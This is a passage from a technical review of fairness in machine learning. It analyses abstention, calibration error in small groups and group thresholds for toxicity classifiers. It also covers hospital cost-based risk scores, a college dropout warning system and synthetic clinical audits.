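The researchers use artificial data to show how a system can violate this. Two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, lie between 0 and 1, and the best prediction is $X_1+X_2$ for everyone. The variance of the outcome around this prediction is $0.1X_1+0.15X_2$ for 90% of people and $0.1X_1+0.15(1-X_2)$ for the other 10%. An uncertainty estimate fitted to everybody mostly follows the majority, so the system answers more often when $X_2$ is low. At $X_1=0.5$ and $X_2=0.1$, the variance is 0.065 for the majority but 0.185 for the minority. The predictions are equally good for both groups over all cases, so the gap in error on answered cases comes entirely from the choice of which cases to answer.

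If the system estimates uncertainty from $X_1$ alone, stricter thresholds reduce the error in both groups, although the overall error is slightly higher than when it uses all the inputs. Leaving out a useful input makes the ranking of cases fairer because that input has opposite meanings in the two groups.

Shah and colleagues prove that sufficiency guarantees monotonic selective risk if the system predicts the outcome's mean given the features and uses its variance as the measure of uncertainty. The guarantee also holds under the weaker condition that, for given features, the mean and variance are the same in every group. Shah and colleagues enforce each condition with a penalty similar to Lee and colleagues', and again need group labels only in training.

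On a dataset of 1,000 people's medical costs, an ordinary model's error rose for both sexes as it answered fewer cases. When the model was trained with the penalty that equalizes mean and variance, the error tended to fall for both. The error for men, the smaller group, averaged over coverage levels, was 0.0120 with the penalty and 0.0175 without it. The test set contained only about 200 people, so the error curves are rough.

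On data about crime in American communities, errors already fell under ordinary training as the model abstained on more cases. The sufficiency penalty lowered the average error for communities that were at least 20% Black from 0.0345 to 0.0296, while the error for other communities rose from 0.0040 to 0.0045. The error for the communities that were at least 20% Black was still more than six times as high. Monotonic selective risk requires each group to benefit from abstention, but it doesn't require the groups to have similar errors.

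### Abstaining without a confidence threshold

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticizes these designs for checking only broad groups, such as men and women, and for relying on confidence or thresholds chosen by the user. It proposes running a statistical test on every subgroup in the data and abstaining only if the evidence rules out every fixed prediction for that subgroup. When a subgroup is too small for the test to be conclusive, the method makes its prediction consistent with those for the broader groups its members belong to, so the system doesn't abstain merely because it has few examples. Relying on broader groups could work poorly for people like the patients with fluid but no chest tube, whose x-rays differ from the usual pattern.

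## Toxicity classifiers: three training methods, each with three later adjustments

Most of these experiments tested one adjustment at a time. Surana applied temperature scaling and abstention to three toxicity classifiers that differ only in their training method, and group-specific thresholds to one of them. Surana concludes that the training method determines which adjustments can work. The measurements support part of this conclusion, but several of the explanations don't fit them, and some of the differences between groups are no larger than chance would produce in groups this small.

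### Three models and nine groups

The three classifiers are DistilBERT models trained on the same 160,000 comments from Civil Comments, one with standard training (ERM), one with reweighting and one with group DRO. Reweighting and group DRO use groups that each combine a label with an identity, such as toxic comments that mention Muslims. Another 20,000 comments were used to choose temperatures and thresholds, and 20,000 more to test the models.

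In the test set, 18,217 comments have no marked identity and serve as the background. The eight identity groups range from 83 comments (mentions of Jewish people) to 566 (mentions of women). Surana describes assigning each comment to the first identity it mentions, but the eight groups and the background add up to 20,644, so some comments must count more than once.

The background probably includes comments that mention an identity. Crowd workers checked only a quarter of the 1.8 million comments for mentions of identity, and the study doesn't mention leaving out the rest. In the version that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tabulated, about 40% of the comments mention an identity, compared with 9% of this test set. If unchecked comments count as background, every comparison between the background and the groups is less reliable, and reweighting and group DRO had to balance groups to which some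 comments were wrongly assigned.

The table shows results for all test comments and for the 276 that mention white people, the group with the largest gap in error rates under ERM:

| | ERM | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comments: AUC | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| All comments: ECE | 0.013 | 0.042 | 0.134 |
| White: BPSN AUC | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| White: BNSP AUC | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
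| White: ECE | 0.087 | 0.257 | 0.135 |
| White: error rate minus background error rate | 0.199 | 0.217 | 0.205 |
| White: benign comments scored above 0.9 | 1 | 19 | 17 |
| White: benign comments scored above 0.99 | 0 | 7 | 6 |

Surana reports the last two rows as percentages, which fit a total of about 183 benign comments.

### Ranking: whole groups moved

Reweighting and group DRO both raised BPSN AUC, which compares a group's benign comments with toxic background comments, for all eight identities. Both lowered BNSP AUC, which compares a group's toxic comments with benign background comments, for all four identities with enough toxic comments to measure it. The ranking of comments within each group hardly changed.

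Lowering the scores of a whole group relative to the background would have the same effects, so an operator could probably get much of the gain in BPSN AUC by subtracting a constant from the ERM model's logits whenever a comment mentions the identity. This requires detecting such mentions, but no retraining.

It would not improve how comments are ranked within each group. The ERM model's AUC was 0.933 for comments that mention Christians, but only 0.763 for those that mention white people and 0.756 for Black people. Neither of the other training methods fixed this.

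Surana interprets a low BPSN AUC together with a high BNSP AUC as a sign that the model treats identity mentions as evidence of toxicity, but calibrated scores can produce the same pattern. About 34% of the comments that mention white people are toxic (about 93 of 276), compared with roughly 7% of background comments. Calibrated scores for this group must average 0.34, so its benign comments will usually score higher than benign background comments unless prediction is nearly perfect.

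The ERM model gave the group's benign comments an average score of 0.214. If the group's scores were calibrated, its toxic comments would average 0.58, by the equation used earlier to explain Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem. The study doesn't report the toxic comments' actual average, so the group's scores could be too high, too low or about right. The ECE doesn't show which, because it counts errors in both directions alike.

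Reweighting lowered the average score of benign comments to 0.129. Calibration would then have required an average of 0.75 for toxic comments, but the lower BNSP AUC suggests that their scores fell too. The conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues described may therefore explain both the better BPSN AUC and the worse calibration.

### Why reweighting produced extreme scores

Reweighting lowered the average score of benign comments but pushed a few of them above 0.99: about seven that mention white people, five that mention Muslims and four that mention gay or lesbian people. The ERM model scored none of them that high. If both models were equally likely to produce such scores, the chance of a seven-to-nothing split among the comments that mention white people would be 1 in 64. The effect is probably real for these two models, but the study's intervals come from resampling test comments, so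 they don't include variation between training runs.

The size of the weights may explain the extreme scores. If the training set resembles the test set, it contains about 740 toxic comments that mention white people and 136,000 benign background comments. The two groups have equal total weight, so one comment from the first counts about as much as 180 from the second. A network can lower the weighted loss by memorizing the few heavily weighted comments and giving them scores close to 0 or 1. It may then give similar comments in the test set extreme scores too, whether or not those scores are correct.

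### How small groups inflate calibration error

Under ERM, the ECE was 0.010 for the background and between 0.039 and 0.144 for the identity groups. Surana calls this difference a hidden fairness violation because the 95% interval for every gap excludes zero. But ECE tends to be higher in small groups even if the model is equally well calibrated for every group.

This is because ECE adds up absolute values. Suppose ten comments each have a score of 0.3 and a true 0.3 chance of being toxic. In one sample two of them may be toxic, and in another four. These deviations from the expected three average out to zero, but their absolute values don't. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this folding bias. If the true gap is zero and its estimate has a standard error of $\sigma$, the estimate's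 expected absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8\sigma$. For the ten comments, this is about 0.12.

For a perfectly calibrated model with $n_b$ comments of score $p_b$ in each bin, the expected ECE is therefore approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\ \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\sqrt{\frac{p_b(1-p_b)}{n_b}}$$

If the distribution of scores stays the same, this falls only with the square root of the group's size. The last column below applies the formula to Surana's 15 bins, assuming that half of each group's comments fall in the lowest bin and the rest are spread evenly over the others. Under this assumption, about 28% of the comments are toxic.

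| Identity | Comments | ECE: ERM | ECE: reweighting | Expected ECE if perfectly calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish | 83 | 0.144 | 0.185 | 0.106 |
| Gay or lesbian | 129 | 0.096 | 0.178 | 0.085 |
| Black | 146 | 0.095 | 0.255 | 0.080 |
| Muslim | 247 | 0.071 | 0.117 | 0.062 |
| White | 276 | 0.087 | 0.257 | 0.058 |
| Christian | 474 | 0.042 | 0.074 | 0.044 |
| Male | 506 | 0.043 | 0.110 | 0.043 |
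| Female | 566 | 0.039 | 0.094 | 0.041 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because groups with fewer toxic comments have fewer mid-range scores and so less noise. Still, chance could account for most of the error in nearly every group under ERM.

The bootstrap intervals also suggest an upward bias. A bootstrap resamples the test comments with replacement, which adds a second round of chance variation to the one already in the data. If an ECE consisted entirely of noise, resampling would therefore multiply it by about $\sqrt2$. For comments that mention Black people, the ECE of 0.095 would become 0.134, and the gap to the background would be about 0.124. The reported gap is 0.085, with an interval from 0.077 to 0.180, whose midpoint is 0.129. The same calculation comes within 0.01 of the midpoint for seven of the eight groups. Midpoints are an imprecise substitute for averages, but an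 upward bias would produce estimates this close to the bottom of their intervals.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured this bias directly in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier and found large calibration errors when they used 15 equal-width bins and 200 images. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. It can also lead developers to choose the wrong recalibration method. Selecting by the standard measure identified the best of three methods for only three of ten image networks, compared with seven for a less biased measure.

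Sadatsafavi and colleagues studied a model that predicts deaths after heart attacks. Its estimated average calibration error was 0.0130 in a test on 500 patients and 0.0044 in a test on 32,000. With 500 patients, even a perfectly calibrated model would have shown an error of about 0.0120. The researchers' most effective correction shrinks the whole curve of estimated errors until the remaining errors, combined with sampling noise, would be expected to produce the observed total. It lowered the 500-patient estimate to 0.0067. They warn that comparing uncorrected errors across groups confuses differences in calibration with differences in sample size.

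This happened in *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues, 2023), which tested a classifier on photographs of skin lesions, with about 20 times as many light-skinned as dark-skinned cases. The classifier's calibration appeared worse for dark skin, but the difference disappeared when the researchers drew a sample of light-skinned cases as small as the dark-skinned group. The same check would be easy to run here by drawing 83 background comments at random many times and comparing their average ECE with the 0.144 for comments that mention Jewish people.

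*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proposes a corrected estimate of ECE that subtracts an approximation of the uncorrected estimate's bias, and notes that this bias may differ between models. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), tests that use the uncorrected estimate reject well-calibrated models too often.

Surana could also have used larger groups. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) uses the standard split of Civil Comments, which reserves 30% of its 447,998 comments, or about 134,000, for testing. That is nearly seven times as many as Surana used.

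Reweighting still harms calibration even after allowing for this criticism. The reweighted model's ECE is about 0.26 on comments that mention white or Black people, three to four times what chance would produce, and the ERM model did much better on the same comments. Sample size also affects ECE less when the true error is large. In *The Confidence Trap* (2026), a study of gender bias in language models, the average ECE fell only from 0.263 with 50 sentences to 0.240 with 500.

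Group DRO made the gaps small enough that all the intervals include zero, but mainly by raising the background's ECE to 0.118. Seven of the eight identity groups also had a higher ECE than under ERM. The overall ECE of 0.134 is inconsistent with the group results, so one of the figures must be wrong or come from a different calculation. An overall ECE can't exceed the weighted average of its parts when all of them use the same bins. To produce 0.134, the comments outside the background would need an average ECE of about 0.30, but none of the eight groups exceeds 0.145.

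### Why temperature scaling changed nothing

Surana tried temperatures between 0.5 and 5 and found that 1.0, which leaves every score unchanged, was best for all three models. Temperature scaling cannot correct a uniform shift of the logits, so this result doesn't rule one out. The study instead attributes the result to the models having no uniform shift, which it says temperature scaling would correct.

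The loss on the validation data is lowest at a temperature of 1 if

$$\sum_i (p_i-y_i)\,z_i=0$$

where $z_i$ is a comment's logit, $p_i$ its score and $y_i$ its label. Scores that are too high on comments with negative logits can balance scores that are too high on comments with positive ones. Suppose training has multiplied everyone's odds by 4, which adds 1.39 to every logit:

| | Ordinary comments | Disputed comments |
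|---|---|---|
| Number | 710 | 290 |
| Share that is toxic | 10% | 50% |
| Score after training | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Score after subtracting 1.39 from the logit | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The best temperature for these comments is 1.0, to one decimal place. A higher temperature would improve the scores of the disputed comments but worsen those of the ordinary ones, and a lower one would do the reverse. Temperature scaling therefore leaves the ECE at 0.23. Platt scaling reduces it to zero by subtracting the 1.39.

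It is still odd that three models with such different scores share the same best temperature. A temperature of 1.0 is plausible for the ERM model because its training minimized the same loss as the temperature search, on similar data. The reweighted model minimized a different loss and produced more extreme scores, so one would expect it to need a temperature above 1. A coarse search grid or an error in the search could explain the result.

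Hansen and colleagues applied isotonic regression to a DistilBERT model trained by ERM on the same dataset. This removed about half of the worst group's calibration error and cut the overall ECE from 0.021 to 0.002. The measurements before and after used the same test comments, so a difference in sample size can't explain the improvement, and some of the groups' miscalibration was probably real. Surana didn't test isotonic regression or Platt scaling, so that study gives no reason to think only retraining can repair such errors.

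### Recentring the group DRO model

As the group DRO model abstained on more comments, its error rate on the rest rose. Surana attributes this to the model's ECE of 0.134, taking it as a sign that confidence no longer tracks correctness. But a model with a high ECE can still rank comments well, and this one had an AUC of 0.928.

The example with the disputed comments has the same combination of symptoms. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier makes 216 errors on 1,000 comments, or 22%. Confidence is 0.69 on ordinary comments and 0.80 on disputed ones, so a system that abstains will drop the ordinary comments first. It then answers only the disputed ones and gets half of them wrong. Subtracting 1.39 from every logit changes confidence to 0.90 on ordinary comments and 0.50 on disputed ones. The system now abstains on the disputed comments, and its error rate falls to 10%. The AUC does not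 change, because the subtraction keeps the scores in the same order.

This fits a proof by Jones and colleagues that any increasing transformation treating positive and negative margins symmetrically leaves selective accuracy the same at every coverage. Dividing the logits by a temperature is symmetric in this way, but adding a constant isn't, so recentring can restore abstention where temperature scaling cannot. An operator could also keep the original scores and use two cut-offs, for example publishing comments below 0.2 and flagging those above 0.98.

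Whether recentring would work on the actual group DRO model depends on the direction of its errors. The model scored 68–76% of benign identity comments higher than ERM did, which suggests an upward shift, but the average increase was only 0.02 to 0.05. If the background's ECE of 0.118 comes from scores that are too high, background scores must have risen more than the scores of benign identity comments did. A single Platt correction would mostly fit the background, which makes up 91% of the data, and could leave the scores of identity comments too low. The correction would probably improve overall calibration and abstention, but the groups might then need separate intercepts.

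Recentring also wouldn't remove the group DRO model's confident errors on harmless comments. The model gave four harmless comments listed in the study scores of 0.98 or 0.99. It did better on another, which ends "is an old white guy. The irony is overwhelming" and scored 0.14, down from 0.65 under ERM.

### Two different group DRO results

Jones and colleagues had found that group DRO made abstention work on Civil Comments and four other datasets. One likely reason for the difference is that Surana's version put little weight on the groups with high losses. At the end of training, the background had 83% of the total group weight, although it had a lower error rate than every identity group.

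The update rule may have caused this. Two passes through 160,000 comments in batches of 16 make 20,000 batches. Suppose a weight grows only when its group appears in the batch. With the study's step size of 0.001, a group that appears in every batch with an average loss of 0.2 has its weight multiplied by $e^{4}$, or about 55. A group with three times the loss that appears in one batch in 20 has its weight multiplied by only $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8. Common groups then gain more weight because they appear more often. Surana had reduced the step size from 0.01 to stabilize training, but this slows all weight growth without removing that advantage.

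The groups also depend on the label, so the background's weight is divided between toxic and benign comments, in proportions the study doesn't report. Toxic comments usually have the higher loss, so they may have received much more than their natural share of about 7%. If toxic and benign comments had ended up with equal weight, a model that fitted the weighted data would have background logits about 2.6 too high. This would explain the background's poor calibration and possibly the failure of abstention.

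Jones and colleagues gave group DRO an easier task. They used only four groups, toxic or benign comments with or without a mention of Christianity, and 269,038 training comments, all marked for identity mentions. Their smallest group had 2,446 comments. They trained the larger BERT model with a lower learning rate for three passes through the data and kept the model from the first pass, which had the best worst-group accuracy. Surana used more groups, which were much smaller, and does not report selecting a model by worst-group accuracy.

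The results partly agree on comments that mention Christians. The gap in error rates between these comments and the background was 0.038 under Surana's ERM model and 0.012 under group DRO. The study's broader claim that group DRO and abstention "do not compose" goes beyond its evidence, because it tested a version that mostly weighted the background and never recentred the scores.

### Which errors remain when the ERM model abstains

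Abstention worked well on average for the ERM model. The table shows the overall error rate, and how much higher the error rate was in each of two groups than in the background:

| Coverage | Overall error | Gap: white | Gap: Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.35% | 0.199 | 0.093 |
| 90% | 2.41% | 0.131 | 0.022 |
| 80% | 1.26% | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| 70% | 0.75% | 0.114 | 0.037 |

At 70% coverage, the system makes about 105 errors on 14,000 comments, down from 1,070 on all 20,000. Moderators have to read the other 6,000. The error rate for comments that mention white people is still about 12%, compared with less than 1% overall. The small changes in the gaps from row to row are probably noise, but this difference is too large to attribute to chance, even if only 70 of the group's comments remain.

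Surana attributes the remaining gap to harmless comments that the model labels toxic with high confidence, and lists five examples, including the remark about the Clintons. Their ERM scores range from 0.65 to 0.91. But with one confidence cut-off for everyone, the system would abstain on all five.

The overall error rates show why. Between 80% and 70% coverage, the system drops 2,000 comments, on which it would have made about 97 errors, a rate of about 5%. Since the ERM model is well calibrated overall, its confidence must be around 0.95 on these comments and at least about that high on the comments it still answers. Only one benign comment that mentions white people scored above 0.9, so nearly all the remaining errors in this group must be toxic comments with scores below about 0.05.

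At a common cut-off, an operator should now worry mainly about abuse that the system lets through, which accounts for most of the remaining harm. The harmless comments about race go to a moderator. Some of these errors may also come from doubtful labels.

The study also reports that the error rate for comments that mention white people never fell below 14% at any coverage with any of the three models. This doesn't match the 12% above, unless that result comes from setting coverage separately within each group. In that case the system would answer 70% of the comments that mention white people, about 193, and the errors could include confident false alarms.

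### Thresholds chosen on a few hundred comments

For the ERM model, Surana also chose a separate threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 for each identity, to bring that identity's error rate as close as possible to the background's. On the test set, the gap for comments that mention white people fell from 0.199 to 0.197, which corresponds to less than one comment. The gap for comments that mention Muslims rose from 0.093 to 0.112, or about five comments.

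The validation set is as large as the test set, so it probably contains fewer than 300 comments that mention white people. With that few comments, an error rate of 24% has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. The error rates at nearby thresholds probably differ by less than this, so the search could easily have chosen a threshold that did best on the validation comments by chance.

The likely obstacle for thresholds is the order of the scores within the group. The AUC is 0.763, so the scores of toxic and benign comments overlap too much for any threshold to bring the error rate down from 24% to the background's 4%. The study's explanation, a small number of benign comments with extreme scores, is less likely because it fits the reweighted model better than the ERM model, the only one on which the study tested thresholds.

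Equal error rates also differ from the aim Hardt and colleagues proposed. A higher threshold for comments that mention white people could bring their false positive rate down to the background's, but it would miss more toxic comments in the group. Surana didn't test this. The experiment shows that thresholds couldn't make up for poor ranking within the group, but not whether they could equalize false positive rates.

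### Choosing a model, and moving it to another site

Of the two fairness methods, Surana considers reweighting more defensible because it is better calibrated overall and still allows abstention. The ERM model looks better than either for an operator who can send uncertain comments to moderators. Its error rate falls fastest as it abstains, and it gave no benign comment in the three groups examined a score above 0.99. An operator who has to decide every comment automatically may still prefer reweighting for its higher BPSN AUC, but the error-rate gap for comments that mention white people was slightly larger with reweighting than with ERM.

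These results probably won't carry over to a different site, so they would need to be tested again there. On HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts, the ERM model's AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.564, close to chance. Part of the drop may come from a change in the task, because the study counts only hate speech as positive there, and a post can be toxic without being hate speech. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling would leave the AUC at 0.564.

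## Hospital risk scores: biased labels and models the hospital cannot retrain

Recalibration, group thresholds and abstention levels all depend on recorded outcomes. American hospitals have relied on risk scores fitted to an outcome that insurers record accurately but that doesn't measure what the hospitals wanted to know.

### Ranking patients by cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial score that hospitals used to choose patients for care management programs, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools were applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The score used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile qualified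 automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider the program for their patients above the 55th.

The researchers compared risk scores with health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all of whom had insurance. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anemia and kidney failure than white patients with the same scores.

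To estimate how this affected access to the program, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation probably overstates how much a better score would raise that share, because it never replaces a healthy white patient with a sicker white one.

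The cause was the label the developer had trained the model to predict, a patient's total medical spending in the following year. The developer assumed that sicker people cost more, which is true, but Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, doctors' treatment of Black patients and lower trust in the health system.

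### Why calibrating to cost keeps the bias

The score was well calibrated as a prediction of cost for both groups. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5%, they were $35,541 and $34,059. Recalibrating the score to cost within each group would therefore have raised Black patients' scores by only about 3–4% relative to white patients', while the difference in illness at the 97th percentile was 26%.

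A short calculation shows why even perfect calibration leaves the bias in place. Suppose that patients in group $a$ receive on average $k_a$ dollars of care per chronic condition, whatever their score. If $C$ is cost, $H$ the number of conditions, $R$ the predicted cost and $A$ the group, calibration within groups means that $E[C\mid R=r,A=a]=r$. It follows that

$$E[H\mid R=r,A=a]=\frac{r}{k_a}$$

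so the group that receives less care per condition is sicker at every score. If $k_a$ is $2,000 for white patients and $1,500 for Black patients, a predicted cost of $6,000 corresponds to three conditions in a white patient and four in a Black patient.

Group thresholds fitted to cost have the same problem. A hospital could set them so that the program enrols the same share of high-cost patients in each group. But a very ill patient who receives little care is labelled low-cost, so leaving that patient out counts as a correct decision. Abstention doesn't help either, because the model may correctly predict, with high confidence, that this patient will cost little.

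To find the bias, a hospital has to compare the health of patients from different groups who have the same score, using a measure that depends less on spending, such as diagnoses, blood pressure or laboratory results. These records are imperfect too. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so a count of diagnoses could understate the difference in health between groups.

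With such data, separate thresholds for each group can correct part of the problem. In the example, a cut-off of $4,500 for Black patients and $6,000 for white patients would select people with three conditions in both groups. This corrects only the average difference between the groups. Within each group, people who struggle to get care would still score lower than equally ill people who get it easily.

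### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the hospital's data, again without race as an input. Among patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted risk, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

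A hospital can use this result without access to the vendor's model, but it needs health records and its own model to predict patients' chronic conditions. In another simulation, the researchers kept the number of patients enrolled at each percentile of the commercial score the same, but changed which patients were chosen. Choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions within each percentile, instead of choosing at random, would raise the share of Black patients in the program from 18.3% to 26.9%.

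The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its national data for about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that combined predictions of health and cost. With that version, the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score was 84% smaller. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule that bars health providers receiving federal money from discriminating through such tools. The rule also requires them to look for tools that use race, sex, age or disability as inputs. Checking for race among the inputs would not have exposed the bias here, because the score didn't use race.

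### Six repairs to a college's warning system

A college in Ontario, like a hospital that buys its risk scores, relies on a vendor's software. The software predicts which students will drop out, and advisers contact the students it flags. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six ways to make such predictions fairer without changing the model. They could not run these tests on the vendor's model, so they trained a replica of the same general type on the college's data and treated it as closed.

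The data cover 168,550 students, of whom 97,599 are domestic and 70,951 international. There are 83,660 women, 84,736 men and 154 students whose gender the records don't give as either. The researchers also compared age groups, from 116,775 students under 25 to 16,259 over 35. They kept a quarter of the records for testing. The six methods work as follows:

- GetFair uses one threshold for everyone, chosen to balance fairness and accuracy.
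- Decoupled classifiers fit a separate logistic regression to each group's scores.
- Reject-option fairness changes only decisions with scores between 0.4 and 0.6, predicting success for the group it treats as disadvantaged and failure for the others.
- Modification with bias scores (MBS) flips predictions whose estimated contribution to unfairness exceeds a fitted limit.
- Bias mitigation uses a second model to estimate how a prediction would change if the student belonged to another group, and replaces some predictions that would change a lot.
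- Group-balanced conformal prediction (GBCP), in the version tested here, sets each group's threshold so that half of its members count as likely to succeed.

The table shows the share of struggling students whom the system misses. These students did not complete their program in the allowed time, but the system predicted that they would, so no adviser contacts them.

| Method | Domestic | International | Women | Men |
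|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated scores, no repair | 43.8% | 56.3% | 56.1% | 40.6% |
| GetFair | 49.9% | 56.4% | 60.9% | 45.0% |
| Decoupled classifiers | 43.8% | 56.3% | 56.1% | 40.6% |
| Reject option | 38.4% | 58.2% | 49.6% | 34.1% |
| MBS | 43.8% | 55.1% | 83.7% | 73.4% |
| Bias mitigation | 43.8% | 77.3% | 56.1% | 40.6% |
| GBCP | 16.4% | 8.7% | 12.1% | 11.8% |

Calibration had already made some of these figures worse. Before calibration, the system missed 37.4% of struggling domestic students and 41.3% of international ones. The researchers had trained the replica on data with extra synthetic examples of the less common outcome, which made the scores for success too low. Calibration raised them, so at a threshold of about 0.5 the system flagged fewer students. The gap between the two groups more than tripled, from 4 to 12.5 percentage points, though McConvey and colleagues describe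 it as widening slightly.

Decoupled classifiers changed no predictions for gender or residency and only 23 for age. One would expect this if the scores were already well calibrated in each group, because a separate regression would have little to correct.

Reject-option fairness and bias mitigation both treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one and gave its members more predictions of success. For residency, the smallest group was international students, who were already more likely to be predicted to succeed. The system also already failed more often to flag those who were struggling. Bias mitigation changed 706 predictions, all for international students. Based on the published rates, about 580 of these students were struggling and lost their flag.

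When the researchers instead treated domestic students as disadvantaged, bias mitigation changed nothing. Reject-option fairness cut the gap in predicted success from 16.1 to 8.6 points, but it missed 49.9% of struggling domestic students, up from 43.8%. These methods count a prediction of success as a benefit, but in a system that exists to offer help, that prediction can leave a struggling student without it.

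### Why the researchers call it theatre

MBS was supposed to give successful students nearly the same chance of being predicted to succeed, whatever their gender. It did this by predicting success for almost everyone. Judging by the published rates and group sizes, about 3,400 of the 4,842 predictions it changed removed a flag from a struggling student.

A very small group may have caused this. Before the repair, the system recognized 96.6% of successful women and 93.1% of successful men, already within the 5-point target. It recognized 66.7% of successful students of unknown gender, or 12 of 18 in the test data. To bring this group within 5 points of the others, the method may have lowered the threshold for all 42,138 students.

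McConvey and colleagues use "fairness theatre" for repairs that improve the fairness figures on an institution's dashboard while the errors affecting students stay the same or get worse. The term doesn't cover methods that are ineffective because they change almost nothing. They attribute fairness theatre to the way institutions buy software rather than to deliberate deception, since a buyer who can adjust only the outputs may improve a fairness figure without being able to fix the underlying problem.

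GBCP reduced the share of missed students the most, but only by flagging about half of all students. It flagged 50% of successful international students, up from 2%. The researchers estimate that advisers can handle flags for roughly 8–25% of students. None of the six methods searched for thresholds that equalize the share of missed students with a fixed number of flags. That would have been a more useful test for a college with few advisers.

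The study doesn't show that group thresholds fail in general, because some of the failures came from choices that another implementation could avoid, such as using group size to define disadvantage or aiming for a success rate of 50%. Its labels are also questionable, because the college counts transfers and withdrawals for lack of money as failures, and some students may have completed their programs only because they received help.

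### Group scaling and group thresholds on synthetic patients

Group thresholds did better in *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), which tests a procedure for auditing and correcting clinical risk models. The study uses only synthetic patients, 12,000 for each of 16 diseases, generated three times for a total of 48 runs. The researchers distorted some features of disadvantaged patients without changing the patients' true risk, then trained boosted trees on the data. The correction aims to equalize errors between patients with different kinds of insurance.

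The first step is Platt scaling with separate parameters for each insurance group $a$:

$$\tilde p_i=\sigma(\alpha_a\,\mathrm{logit}(\hat p_i)+\beta_a)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\mathrm{logit}$ is its inverse. The procedure fits $\alpha_a$ and $\beta_a$ with patient $i$ weighted by $w_i=\pi_a/e(x_i)$, where $\pi_a$ is the group's share of all patients and $e(x_i)$ is the estimated probability that a patient with features $x_i$ belongs to the group. Patients who are unusual for their group therefore count more.

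The second step chooses a threshold for each group to minimize the equalized-odds difference, which for two groups is

$$\mathrm{EOD}=\max\bigl(|\mathrm{TPR}_a-\mathrm{TPR}_b|,\ |\mathrm{FPR}_a-\mathrm{FPR}_b|\bigr)$$

With more than two groups, the procedure uses the largest difference between any pair. Overall accuracy must stay at or above 96% of its original value. These are the average results on test patients:

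| | Equalized-odds difference | Group ECE | Runs with a smaller difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.509 | 0.064 | |
| After Platt scaling | 0.518 | 0.058 | 19 of 48 |
| After group thresholds as well | 0.224 | 0.058 | 48 of 48 |

Platt scaling slightly improved calibration but had no reliable effect on equalized odds, probably in part because the groups have different rates of disease.

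Platt scaling keeps patients in the same order within each group if $\alpha_a$ is positive, so different thresholds on the original scores would select the same patients. A hospital that only sends alerts could skip the scaling. It needs the scaled scores if doctors read them as probabilities, as Roy and colleagues say they do with predictions of death in intensive care.

This test favoured thresholds because the labels were reliable and the thresholds minimized the measure the researchers reported. Some of the improvement may have come from worse predictions for the better-served groups.

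Roy and colleagues also tested whether an audit can distinguish a faulty model from faulty labels. Their diagnostic measures how strongly predictions respond to suspect features and how far a group's labels are from the predictions. It classified all 144 controlled cases correctly. But when the researchers gave it the wrong features to examine, it identified none of 48 faulty models and found no material disparity in 36 of them. In the test of faulty labels, about 40% of uninsured patients' labels were randomly wrong, so they disagreed with the predictions. The diagnostic would probably miss a bias like the one in the cost-based score, because that model predicted its biased label accurately for both groups.

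A hospital may also use a purchased model on patients unlike those it was trained on. Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, applied three leading melanoma classifiers to 603 images from a New York cancer centre without retraining them. They found that such models often overestimate risk and have calibration problems on new data. A hospital could correct this by recalibrating the model on its own patients, but only for groups with enough data. The New York data had so few patients with darker skin that the researchers evaluated only the two lightest of six skin types.

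### When unequal performance doesn't mean misjudgment

A model can estimate every patient's risk correctly and still make more errors in one group than in another. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that this is to be expected whenever the groups differ in the features that determine risk. Suppose a model gives patients their true risk of 10%, 40% or 90%, and a hospital treats those above 50%:

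| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 10% risk | 700 | 400 |
| Patients at 40% risk | 100 | 400 |
| Patients at 90% risk | 200 | 200 |
| Ill patients | 290 | 380 |
| Ill patients whom the hospital misses | 110 (38%) | 200 (53%) |
| Correct decisions | 870 (87%) | 780 (78%) |

The model misjudges nobody. Group B has more patients whose illness is hard to predict from the available features.

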